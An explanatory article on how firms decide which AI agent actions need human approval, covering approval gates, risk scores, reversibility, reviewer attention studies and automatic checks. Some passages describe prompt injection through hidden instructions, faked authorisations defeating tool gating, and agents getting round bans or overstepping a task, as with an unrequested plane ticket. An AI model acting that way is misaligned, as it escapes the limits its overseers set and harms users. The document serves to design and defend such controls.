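# How to decide what autonomous software agents may do without human approval

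## What is decided when a software agent is allowed to act without approval?

A software agent is an AI model that acts through software tools. It can run commands, edit files and records, move money and send messages, and it chooses its own steps towards a goal a person has set. Firms use agents to write programs, answer customers and keep records in order. Someone in each firm has to decide which actions an agent can take immediately and which need a person's approval. Requiring approval every time is slow, and most of what agents do is harmless, but if no action needs approval, a customer may be the first person to notice a mistake.

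Developers define agents slightly differently. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a model with tools and instructions, and requires the model to control the course of the work, which excludes simple chatbots. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition that covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The looser definition suits questions of permission better, because the tools determine what a mistake can affect. Neither definition requires an agent to work alone, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and autonomy scales, most agents are not fully autonomous.

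### An agent in a small firm

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to maintain its database of a few thousand customers. The agent has tools for five actions.

| Action | What the agent does | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Looks up one customer's address and orders | It opens the wrong customer's record |
| Edit a draft | Rewords a newsletter that nobody has sent yet | It overwrites a colleague's corrections |
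| Delete old rows | Removes customers with no order in five years | A wrong date removes active customers too |
| Issue a refund | Returns money to a customer's card | It pays the wrong person, or pays twice |
| Email all customers | Sends one message to the whole list | It announces a price the firm cannot honour |

The actions in question are ordinary. OpenAI's examples of agent tools include querying a customer database, updating a record, sending emails and starting a refund. Only the first action in the table changes nothing, and even reading a record can still expose someone's private details.

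### From proposal to execution

Each time the agent uses one of these tools, it makes a tool call, which is a single request for a single operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the technical documentation for its Claude models, sets out the sequence. For the deletion of old rows it would run like this:

1. The firm's programmer describes the tool to the model: its name, what it does and which inputs it takes, in this case a cut-off date. The model receives this description and never the code behind it.
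2. The manager types an instruction, such as "clear out the customers who have left".
3. The model produces a structured request containing the tool's name and a date. Nothing has yet happened to the database.
4. The firm's own program reads the request and runs the deletion.
5. The program sends the result back to the model (say, "412 rows deleted"), and the model either makes another call or finishes.

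The model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own". Other code always carries out its requests. An approval gate goes between the third and fourth steps and holds an action until a person or an automatic check allows it. The gate can inspect the tool's name, the date and whatever else the firm passes to it. It can then let the call run, send it to the manager, or refuse it and return the refusal to the model as the result.

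Tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, are an exception that a firm could easily overlook. A call to one of these tools has usually finished before the firm's program receives any trace of it, so an approval gate in that program comes too late. The firm instead has to decide whether to enable the tool at all.

An instruction to the agent, such as "never delete anything without asking", is not a gate in this sense, because the model may misread it. An attacker may also hide contrary instructions in text that the agent has to process (prompt injection), and a customer database is full of text that outsiders wrote. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from the cloud provider AWS, therefore recommends enforcing the rules at a gateway outside the agent, before anything can execute.

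### Four ways to arrange authority

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) turned the scale into a general method for deciding what to automate and how far. At the lowest level the computer gives no help, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels are more useful here. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level six the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level seven the computer acts and then informs the human.

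These levels apply to tool calls almost unchanged. Under the strictest arrangement short of a ban, a person approves each action. The manager sees "delete all customers with no order since December 2021" and clicks yes or no. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, recommend this for decisions too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, such as a large financial transaction that nobody can reverse. They add that the person needs enough context to understand what they are approving, and that someone who must approve many requests has little time for each. If the manager is away and requests have no time limit, the agent may wait indefinitely, so AWS advises passing overdue requests to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default.

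The manager could instead set an action envelope, which is a set of actions and limits within which the agent may act alone while a person keeps the power to veto. For refunds, the envelope might cover orders from the last thirty days, up to €50 each and ten a day, with an hour's delay before each payment. If payments went out within a second, the manager would have no time to veto them. Shavit and colleagues suggest also adding a time limit, so that the agent stops periodically until a person reviews and renews its authority. Plan Mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, applies a similar idea to a single task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before work begins, and can still step in while the agent carries it out.

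Under a looser arrangement, the agent acts first and reports afterwards. Shavit and colleagues recommend keeping a ledger of the agent's actions, because it lets the user review far more actions than they could approve, without slowing the work much. They add that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. In one of their hypothetical cases, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund, so even an accurate report of the purchase would not have helped.

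Finally, the firm can forbid an action, most simply by withholding the tool. A person can still do the job by hand, as at the bottom of the old scale. But Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent could get round a ban by emailing a human and persuading them to take the forbidden step. In the small firm, if the manager forbids emails to the whole list but allows emails to single customers, the agent can also get round the ban by sending several thousand single emails, so the limit has to cover the total as well as each call.

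### Why the whole agent is the wrong unit

One way to decide what an agent may do without approval is to choose a single level of autonomy for it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the best-developed recent scheme of this kind. It defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its example is an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and is always asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the agent offers search queries and summaries while the user does the planning. When the user is an approver, the agent works alone and stops only for things like passwords or a final sign-off. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop.

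Feng and colleagues make a good case that autonomy is a design choice. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple job. But choosing a single level of autonomy does not tell the manager of the small firm which actions she should approve. If every action needs approval, she has to sign off each time the agent reads a record. If none does, the agent can email the entire customer list on its own. The approver level falls between the two, but someone still has to decide which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, since it may be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential.

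Parasuraman and colleagues applied their scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, rather than giving each system a single level. A machine could therefore be highly automatic at the first and barely automatic at the last. Current products go further and set permissions for particular actions. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

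Authorising an action by name alone is sometimes too broad. Deleting rows from a test copy of the database and deleting them from the live one may use the same tool with different inputs. Deleting with a cut-off date of 2015 and deleting with a cut-off date of yesterday certainly do. Anthropic similarly notes that the same agent has access to different data, and faces different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone. Authorisation should therefore cover an action with particular inputs in a particular setting. Unsupervised authority means permission to carry out a class of such actions without a person approving each one.

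There are two fair objections to deciding permission for each action instead of setting one level for the whole agent. The first is that outsiders who deal with an agent may want a simple statement of how far it can act alone. Feng and colleagues propose that third parties issue certificates stating an agent's maximum level, but under their own renewal rules, a new tool or environment can invalidate a certificate. The second objection is more serious because a sequence of steps can cause harm even when each step looks innocent, as when an agent reads a private record and then sends an ordinary email that contains it. A gate that checks each call in isolation will miss this. The gate can catch such sequences by treating the agent's earlier actions as part of the context, which takes more work but doesn't require returning to one level for everything.

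### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule for letting actions through can fail by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a useful one. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Blocking every action reduces the miss rate to zero but makes the agent nearly worthless, while allowing every action eliminates false alarms but lets all the dangerous actions through.

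It is hard to decide how often to require approval because dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, and about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a person who approved every call would review roughly 1,000 requests to find eight irreversible ones. The figure is only a rough guide because Claude judged each call from limited context. Nearly half of the sample was software work, so a firm that sends a lot of customer email should expect a different share.

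Even an automatic check can stop mostly harmless calls when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose eight calls in 1,000 are dangerous, and a check catches seven of them but also stops 5% of the harmless calls. It then stops about 57 calls, of which about 50 are harmless. The manager who reviews them learns that a stopped call is usually harmless, and so is less likely to be alert to the seven dangerous ones.

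False alarms and misses also affect different people. False alarms delay and irritate staff every day, while a miss may have no effect on staff for months and then harm several thousand customers at once. A firm that adjusts its approval requirements only in response to complaints would probably drift towards allowing more actions without approval.

### The two criteria

A risk score is a number or grade, assigned by a person or a model, for how likely an action is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool low, medium or high, and to use the rating to trigger extra checks or call in a human. In Anthropic's study, Claude scored individual tool calls rather than whole tools, from 1, where an error would have no consequences, to 10, where it could do substantial harm. For the small firm, reading a record would presumably score near the bottom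 and emailing all customers well above that. The manager then picks a threshold, and calls that score above it wait for her approval.

The other criterion is reversibility, which covers whether an action's effects can be undone, who can undo them, what that would take and how long it remains possible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) observe in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not indicate whether a mistake made with it can be put right. Restoration brings back the original state, as when a firm recovers deleted rows from a fresh backup. Compensation is a further action that reaches an acceptable state without bringing back the old one, such as sending a correction to an email that cannot be recalled from several thousand inboxes. An action's reversibility can depend on the inputs to the call, the backups available and who has the authority to use them. Waghmare and Sufi say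 explicitly that reversibility should complement judgements of severity, not replace them, since an action that someone can later make good may still do serious harm in the meantime.

Official and commercial guidance often combines impact and reversibility. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, tells organisations to define checkpoints for human approval at "high-stakes or irreversible actions". In joint guidance of May 2026, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand used impact alone, asking for human approval of high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. OpenAI treats reversibility as one factor in the risk rating, alongside write access, account permissions and money. AWS uses both criteria. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions run with notice to the operator,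 and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. Under that last rule, a one-line reply to a single customer needs approval just as a message to the whole list does, because nobody can unsend either of them.

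## How much protection does human approval give?

Under most of this guidance, a person reviews risky or irreversible actions before the agent takes them. This protects the firm only if the reviewer refuses the bad ones. A manager who approves everything spends time on reviews but prevents no harm. The case for requiring approval depends on how many dangerous actions reviewers catch.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

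Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of human approval. The company published it in August, when it replaced approval prompts with an automatic check as the default for most subscribers to its programming agent. In this check, a model reviews the agent's tool calls. For the test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers with the automatic check on the same commands.

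The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for a firm that plans to use both. The check missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of those, or about 5%. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, people would have caught about 16. Six is a small number, but one would expect people to catch fewer than 16. Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that you can multiply two reviewers' miss rates together only if the reviewers fail independently, and they usually don't, because some cases are hard for everyone.

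People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's refusal rate stayed about the same.

The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to reviewers in general. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may not have known which files mattered. A developer whose production database is at stake would probably look harder. The experiment also didn't measure false alarms. And Anthropic sells the product, which is more useful to customers if they can leave it running. Still, even if developers working in their own codebases caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

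The comparison is with typical reviewers rather than careful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article, warns that the check is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still recommends that people review such changes themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an outside developer, agrees that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't make them safe, but points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the commands.

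### What users approve in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is only weak evidence that many of them approve by reflex, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent check. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, and the automatic reviewer approved 713 of those. That is 99%, a slightly higher rate than that of Claude Code users. You can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by their approval rates unless you also know how many of the requests were bad, so the swapped prompt is better evidence.

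The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They evidently read the plans, but they may be checking whether a plan is what they wanted rather than whether it is dangerous. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also treats planning with the agent and watching it in real time as separate kinds of oversight. Reviewing plans seems a good way to keep an agent on the right task, but it may not catch a single destructive step in a long plan.

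Many users have also turned off some of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains.

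Anthropic's other comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, meant a severity grade of 7 or more. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically checked ones.

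But nobody assigned these sessions at random, and users who keep manual approval may do so because their work is more dangerous, which alone could produce the gap. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions of one kind more often, that kind would look safer. Many users had also written broad rules, so some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may have come from commands that no person saw. The comparison shows that serious mistakes get past manual approval in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that the automatic check would have prevented them.

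### Attention, repetition and the rate of bad actions

Independent research mostly supports the idea that attention declines over time. Ghanem summarises older work on automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey found this tendency in experts as well as novices, and training did not remove it. People became vigilant again when the machine's reliability varied.

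Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found something similar in open-source projects. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had proposed. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in those projects went down over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would justify higher approval. They favour habituation as the explanation because comments fell, though people also have less to comment on when the code is good.

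A third possible explanation comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. It suggests that repeated approval can reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If so, a firm that loosens its rules because the manager always says yes is wrongly assuming that she has come to trust the agent.

Even careful or well-informed developers seem to approve some agent actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and the difference from other developers was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%), even after adjustment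 for how long and how often they had used agents. The data are self-reported, the sample was not representative, and knowing about incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness. But a firm shouldn't expect a warning email to solve the problem. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

Some experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising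 an agent that operated a screen were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, because they were conservative and often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected.

Yan's results probably conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, so participants were constantly reminded that refusing was sometimes right. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or amount, and participants had nothing to do but supervise. Anthropic's test was closer to most firms' situation, because the testers were busy with a coding task and met one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones.

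The wording and frequency of requests don't fully explain why people approve them. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 67% of the time. Some of those actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Reading private messages was harder to defend, but 17 of the 23 people asked about it said yes.

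*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested whether people notice mistakes that nothing draws attention to. Its 36 participants used an agent for programming tasks, and some of the agent's code contained a hidden defect that still passed the supplied tests. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking a reviewer "are you sure?" is unlikely to help.

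A visible failure seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task on which the tests had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are very small and the tasks differed in difficulty. But if the effect is real, people reviewing an agent that is right 99% of the time will be inattentive for nearly all of their working day.

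### A rule for when to ask

Since approval catches only some mistakes and costs something each time, a firm can work out roughly when it is worth having. The following rule is an illustration, not a policy that anyone has tested. It needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- L, the loss if it is wrong and nobody undoes it
- r, the chance that someone undoes it
- k, the cost of undoing it
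- q, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches
- c, the cost of asking

A wrong action does expected damage of (1 − r)L + rk, because either nobody undoes it and the firm loses L, or somebody does and the firm pays k. If the agent acts without asking, the average cost is p times that damage. If it asks, the firm pays c and still suffers the share 1 − q of the damage that the reviewer lets through. Asking is cheaper when

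**q × p × [(1 − r)L + rk] > c**

Suppose the small firm's deletion of old customer rows is wrong one time in a thousand (p = 0.001), a permanent loss would cost $50,000, and the manager's attention costs $2 per request. With the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment and no way to recover the rows, asking is worth 0.136 × 0.001 × $50,000, or $6.80. That is more than $2, so the agent should ask. If a backup gives a 95% chance of recovery for $200 of work, the expected damage falls to $2,690 and asking is worth only about $0.37, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

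| Reviewer's catch rate | Value of asking, no undo | Value of asking, 95% chance of undo |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (late in a session) | $2.50 | $0.13 |
| 13.6% (average tester) | $6.80 | $0.37 |
| 59.6% (supervising full time) | $29.80 | $1.60 |
| 100% | $50.00 | $2.69 |

The backup makes more difference than any plausible improvement in the reviewer. With it, even a reviewer who catches 59.6% of mistakes isn't worth $2 a request. By the same calculation, it is worth little to have a person review everything that an automatic check has already passed. In Anthropic's experiment, people added 6 catches in 1,053, so asking them about the irrecoverable deletion is worth about $0.28.

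The rule above is a special case of the choice between asking and acting in Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, with the reviewer's mistakes and the chance of undoing written out separately. The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that guessed from an email whether its reader wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open the calendar, ask first, or do nothing. Horvitz assigned each option one value if the user wanted the help and another if not, then weighted these values by the probability that the user wanted it. Doing nothing is best when that probability is below a lower threshold, acting is best when it is above a higher one, and asking is best in between. Horvitz warned about "costly undoing" but gave it no term of its own.

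*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler threshold. An agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. This is the same rule with a perfect reviewer and no undo. If asking costs $2 and an error costs $50,000, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.996% likely to be right. With the 13.6% reviewer and the backup, the threshold falls to about 99.5%. Both thresholds require a precise estimate of the agent's chance of being right, and most of the models tested in the paper misjudged their own accuracy.

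The rule leaves out several things, most of which count against asking for approval. For example, a reviewer can refuse a good action. In Yan's study, participants who had to review every action refused about 6% of those the task required. If each such refusal cost the firm $20 in lost work, that would add nearly $1.20 to the average cost of a request. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead compares the agent's chance of success with that of whoever takes over, so it accounts for cases where handing work to someone less reliable makes the result worse.

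Waiting for an answer can cost more than the time a person spends giving it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a charge for each period the agent spends waiting for a person. If the manager takes an hour to answer and an idle hour costs $10, asking about the irrecoverable deletion is no longer justified, because it is worth only $6.80. Spending less on each review also lowers the catch rate, because a glance catches little. People in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each decision, which costs 11 cents at $50 an hour.

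Each request may also make the next one less useful. At the early-session catch rate of 17%, asking about the irrecoverable deletion is worth $8.50, but after 50 other prompts it is worth only $2.50. Asking about trivial things therefore uses up attention that the firm will need later. However, the rule leaves out a reason to ask more often. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $50, but a small firm that could not survive the larger loss might reasonably pay more than $50 to avoid the risk.

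A risk score estimates p and L, while reversibility concerns r and k. The two deletions have the same p and L, so a score based on those alone would be the same for both, although asking is worth $6.80 for one and $0.37 for the other. If the scorer has already lowered L because a backup exists, as OpenAI's advice to count reversibility in the rating might encourage, applying r as well counts the backup twice. Reversibility alone can't distinguish a reply to one customer from an announcement to all of them, because r is zero for both. If each is wrong one time in a thousand, and a bad reply costs $100 while a bad announcement costs $50,000, asking is worth just over a cent for the reply and $6.80 for the announcement.

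## How does a risk score decide which actions go ahead?

In its simplest form, a risk score is p × L, the chance that an action is wrong times the loss if it is. For example, a reply to one customer might score 10 cents (0.001 × $100), and an announcement to all customers $50 (0.001 × $50,000). If the threshold is $5, the agent can send the reply on its own but needs a manager's approval to send the announcement.

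Real scores are rarely in dollars, because few firms know how often their agent makes each kind of mistake or what the mistake would cost. An insurer can count past claims, but the small firm has to rely on a person or a model to read a description of the action and pick a number or grade that seems right. Multiplying likelihood by severity is harder to justify when the scores are judgement-based. If each gets a grade from 1 to 5, a trivial mistake that happens constantly (5 × 1) scores the same as a disaster that almost never happens (1 × 5). That would make sense if the disaster were five times as bad as the trivial mistake, but it could easily be ten thousand times as bad.

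People can grade a whole tool once, before the agent starts work. A model usually grades individual calls, because a busy agent makes thousands of them. The threshold expresses how much risk the firm will accept, so someone responsible for the firm's losses should set it.

### AURA's weighted average

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) describes a more elaborate score, which an agent's software can compute before each action. A model first lists the action's contexts, which are circumstances that affect the risk, such as an untrusted website. It then proposes dimensions, or kinds of concern to check. For an agent that fills in sign-up forms, these are consent, autonomy, privacy, reversibility and cascading impact. The model scores the action from 0 to 1 on each dimension, in every context where that dimension applies. People can correct the dimensions, scores and weights, and the software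 saves scores to reuse when the same action comes up again. Each score has to cover both likelihood and severity, because the method doesn't score them separately.

AURA combines the scores in two steps. Within a dimension, it takes a weighted average over the contexts. If the untrusted website has a weight of 0.8 and a privacy score of 0.7, and the late hour has a weight of 0.2 and a score of 0.1, the action's privacy score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.58. AURA then averages across the dimensions and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100:

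**total = 100 × (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + uₙsₙ) / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)**

Here s is the score on a dimension and u is the importance someone has given that dimension. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer sample thresholds. The agent goes ahead if the total score is below 30, the software applies some safeguard if it is between 30 and 60, and the software escalates the action to a person if it is above 60. Their sign-up agent scores 58, so it pauses, asks the user which email address to use and verifies the user's identity.

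Suppose the small firm's agent is about to delete the old customer rows and there is no backup. The model scores the deletion 0.1 on consent, autonomy, privacy and cascading impact, and 1.0 on reversibility. With equal weights, the total is 100 × 1.4 / 5, or 28, which is low enough for the agent to go ahead. But the agent should have asked first, because asking before this same deletion was worth $6.80 and cost $2 in the earlier example.

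AURA also measures how concentrated the risk is, by multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by 200. For the deletion, the standard deviation is 0.36, so the concentration is 72 out of a possible 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers when the total is low but the concentration is high. A firm that followed this advice would catch the deletion. But the sample thresholds use only the total, and the paper doesn't specify how much concentration is too much, so the firm would have to choose a second threshold itself.

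Choosing it would be difficult because both numbers fall as the list of dimensions grows. In the table below, one dimension always scores 1.0 and the others score 0.1.

| Number of dimensions | Total | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 72 |
| 10 | 19 | 54 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 39 |

The deletion is equally dangerous in each row. It looks safer only because it has been checked for more problems that it doesn't have. AURA's users may well end up with long lists of dimensions, since Satta Chiris and Mishra draw the core ones from eleven governance frameworks and encourage users to add others for particular fields and actions. They give an example in which core dimensions get 50% of the weight, field-specific ones 40% and action-specific ones 10%. With these weights, a maximal score on every action-specific dimension adds only 10 points. The remaining dimensions would have to average more than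 0.22 for the total to reach 30.

The firm could raise the weight on reversibility from 1 to 1.2. The deletion's total would then rise from 28 to about 31, and the agent could no longer proceed without a safeguard. But the decision would depend on which weight the firm chose, and the method provides no way to tell which is right.

### Letting the worst dimension decide

AURA divides its total by the combined weight of the dimensions, which lets harmless dimensions offset a dangerous one. If the dimensions were separate losses in dollars, the firm would add them up, and a $50,000 loss of data would still count as $50,000 when the privacy loss was zero. Instead of averaging, the firm could let the highest score decide. The deletion would then score 100 and go to the manager, however many other dimensions there were.

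Letting the worst dimension decide causes more false alarms than averaging the scores. If the model has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a harmless action a high score on each dimension, independently of the others, this rule stops 23% of harmless actions with five dimensions and 40% with ten. These errors have much less effect on an average. The rule therefore works best with a few dimensions that the model can judge well. An average is probably better for comparing overall exposure, such as when deciding which of several agents to review first.

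AURA allows both, because users can add rules that override the total. One of its example rules escalates an action if its legal risk is at least medium or its overall risk is high. The small firm could add a rule that escalates anything scoring above 0.8 on reversibility, which would escalate the deletion regardless of its average score.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives another reason to be wary of averages. Its scoring system for agentic AI reached version 0.8 in March 2026, as Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP tells assessors not to average the scores of different vulnerabilities, because the scores are ordinal. They put vulnerabilities in order, but the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. The same objection applies to averaging judged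 scores across dimensions. It also applies to part of OWASP's own formula:

**score = [C + (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T] × M**

C is the flaw's rating under CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. F is the sum of ten characteristics of the agent, such as its tools, its memory and its ability to change its own instructions, each graded 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects how far attackers have developed a way to exploit the flaw, and is normally 0.97. M is 1 if the system has no proven safeguards and falls to 0.67 if it has strong ones. The formula therefore starts with the flaw's CVSS rating and raises it part of the way to 10 according to what the agent can do.

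In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running online assistant. The flaw rates 2.1 on the standard scale. The agent's characteristics add up to 6.5, which raises the score to 7.1 and moves the flaw from the low band to the high one. One of the ten characteristics, whether the agent can act without human approval, is rated 0.5. If a human had to approve every action, that rating would be 0 and the score would drop to 6.7, at the upper end of the medium band. The lower score assumes that human approval reduces the risk, which Anthropic's experiment with swapped commands gives some reason to doubt.

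The ten characteristics do not include reversibility. OWASP's scoring system rates a weakness in a whole system, so it can help the small firm decide whether to give the agent a refund tool at all, but not which refunds need approval.

### Grades for whole tools

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) present a method called risk-aware causal gating, which grades each tool as low, medium or high risk. A low-risk tool only reads information or changes the agent's own working notes. A medium-risk tool changes the user's data, but the change is reversible or has little effect. A high-risk tool does something that is irreversible, is visible to outsiders or transfers value. In the small firm, reading a record would be low risk, editing a draft medium, and the other three actions high.

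Two people independently graded the 100 tools in Iyer and Babu's benchmark. When they disagreed, for instance over whether creating a draft was low or medium risk, the benchmark used the higher grade. Iyer and Babu argue that grading a tool too high only adds an authorisation step, while grading it too low can expose a dangerous capability. This is a good argument if software can carry out the authorisation, but if a person has to do it, each unnecessary step also takes up that person's attention.

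The grades affect the agent in two ways. First, they influence which route the software picks towards a goal. Each step adds 1 to the route's total, plus a penalty multiplied by λ, a number the firm chooses. The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk one, and the software picks the route with the lowest total. With λ at 2, the setting Iyer and Babu recommend, a high-risk step adds 1 + 2 × 4, or 9, so the software will choose eight low-risk steps over one high-risk step.

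Second, the software hides medium- and high-risk tools from the model until it has recorded a specific authorisation. For example, the email-sending tool stays hidden until "recipient confirmed" is on record. An agent asked to summarise an email never receives the sending tool, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it forward anything. If only the user can give the authorisation, the software stops and asks for it.

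Iyer and Babu tested this with seven models on 80 tasks, each with three versions of a hidden malicious instruction. They compared it with an older filter that shows the model only the tools it needs next, regardless of risk. Every model made the attacker's high-risk call in 25% of trials with the older filter and in none with risk-aware gating. The 25% comes from the benchmark's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut, so it isn't an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The result supports the narrower claim that a model can't misuse a tool that the software withholds from it.

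Gating fails if the attacker can fake the authorisation. The rate went back up to 25% when the hidden instructions could do so. Iyer and Babu therefore require authorisations to come from the user or from verified information, never from free text. In their benchmark, though, the agent obtains "deletion approved" by using the tool that reads the file. For customer records, the manager would presumably want to give that approval herself.

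The grades don't account for a tool's inputs, so a reply to one customer and an announcement to every customer may get the same grade. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the grades also don't reflect harm from combining steps that are safe individually.

### Rules instead of a total

Auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code that Anthropic compared with human testers, doesn't calculate a total. Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed sequence, in which the first step that applies to a tool call settles it:

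1. If the user has written a rule to allow, deny or ask about this command, that rule normally decides.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, go ahead, apart from a few exceptions such as protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that either allows the call or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way.

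After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

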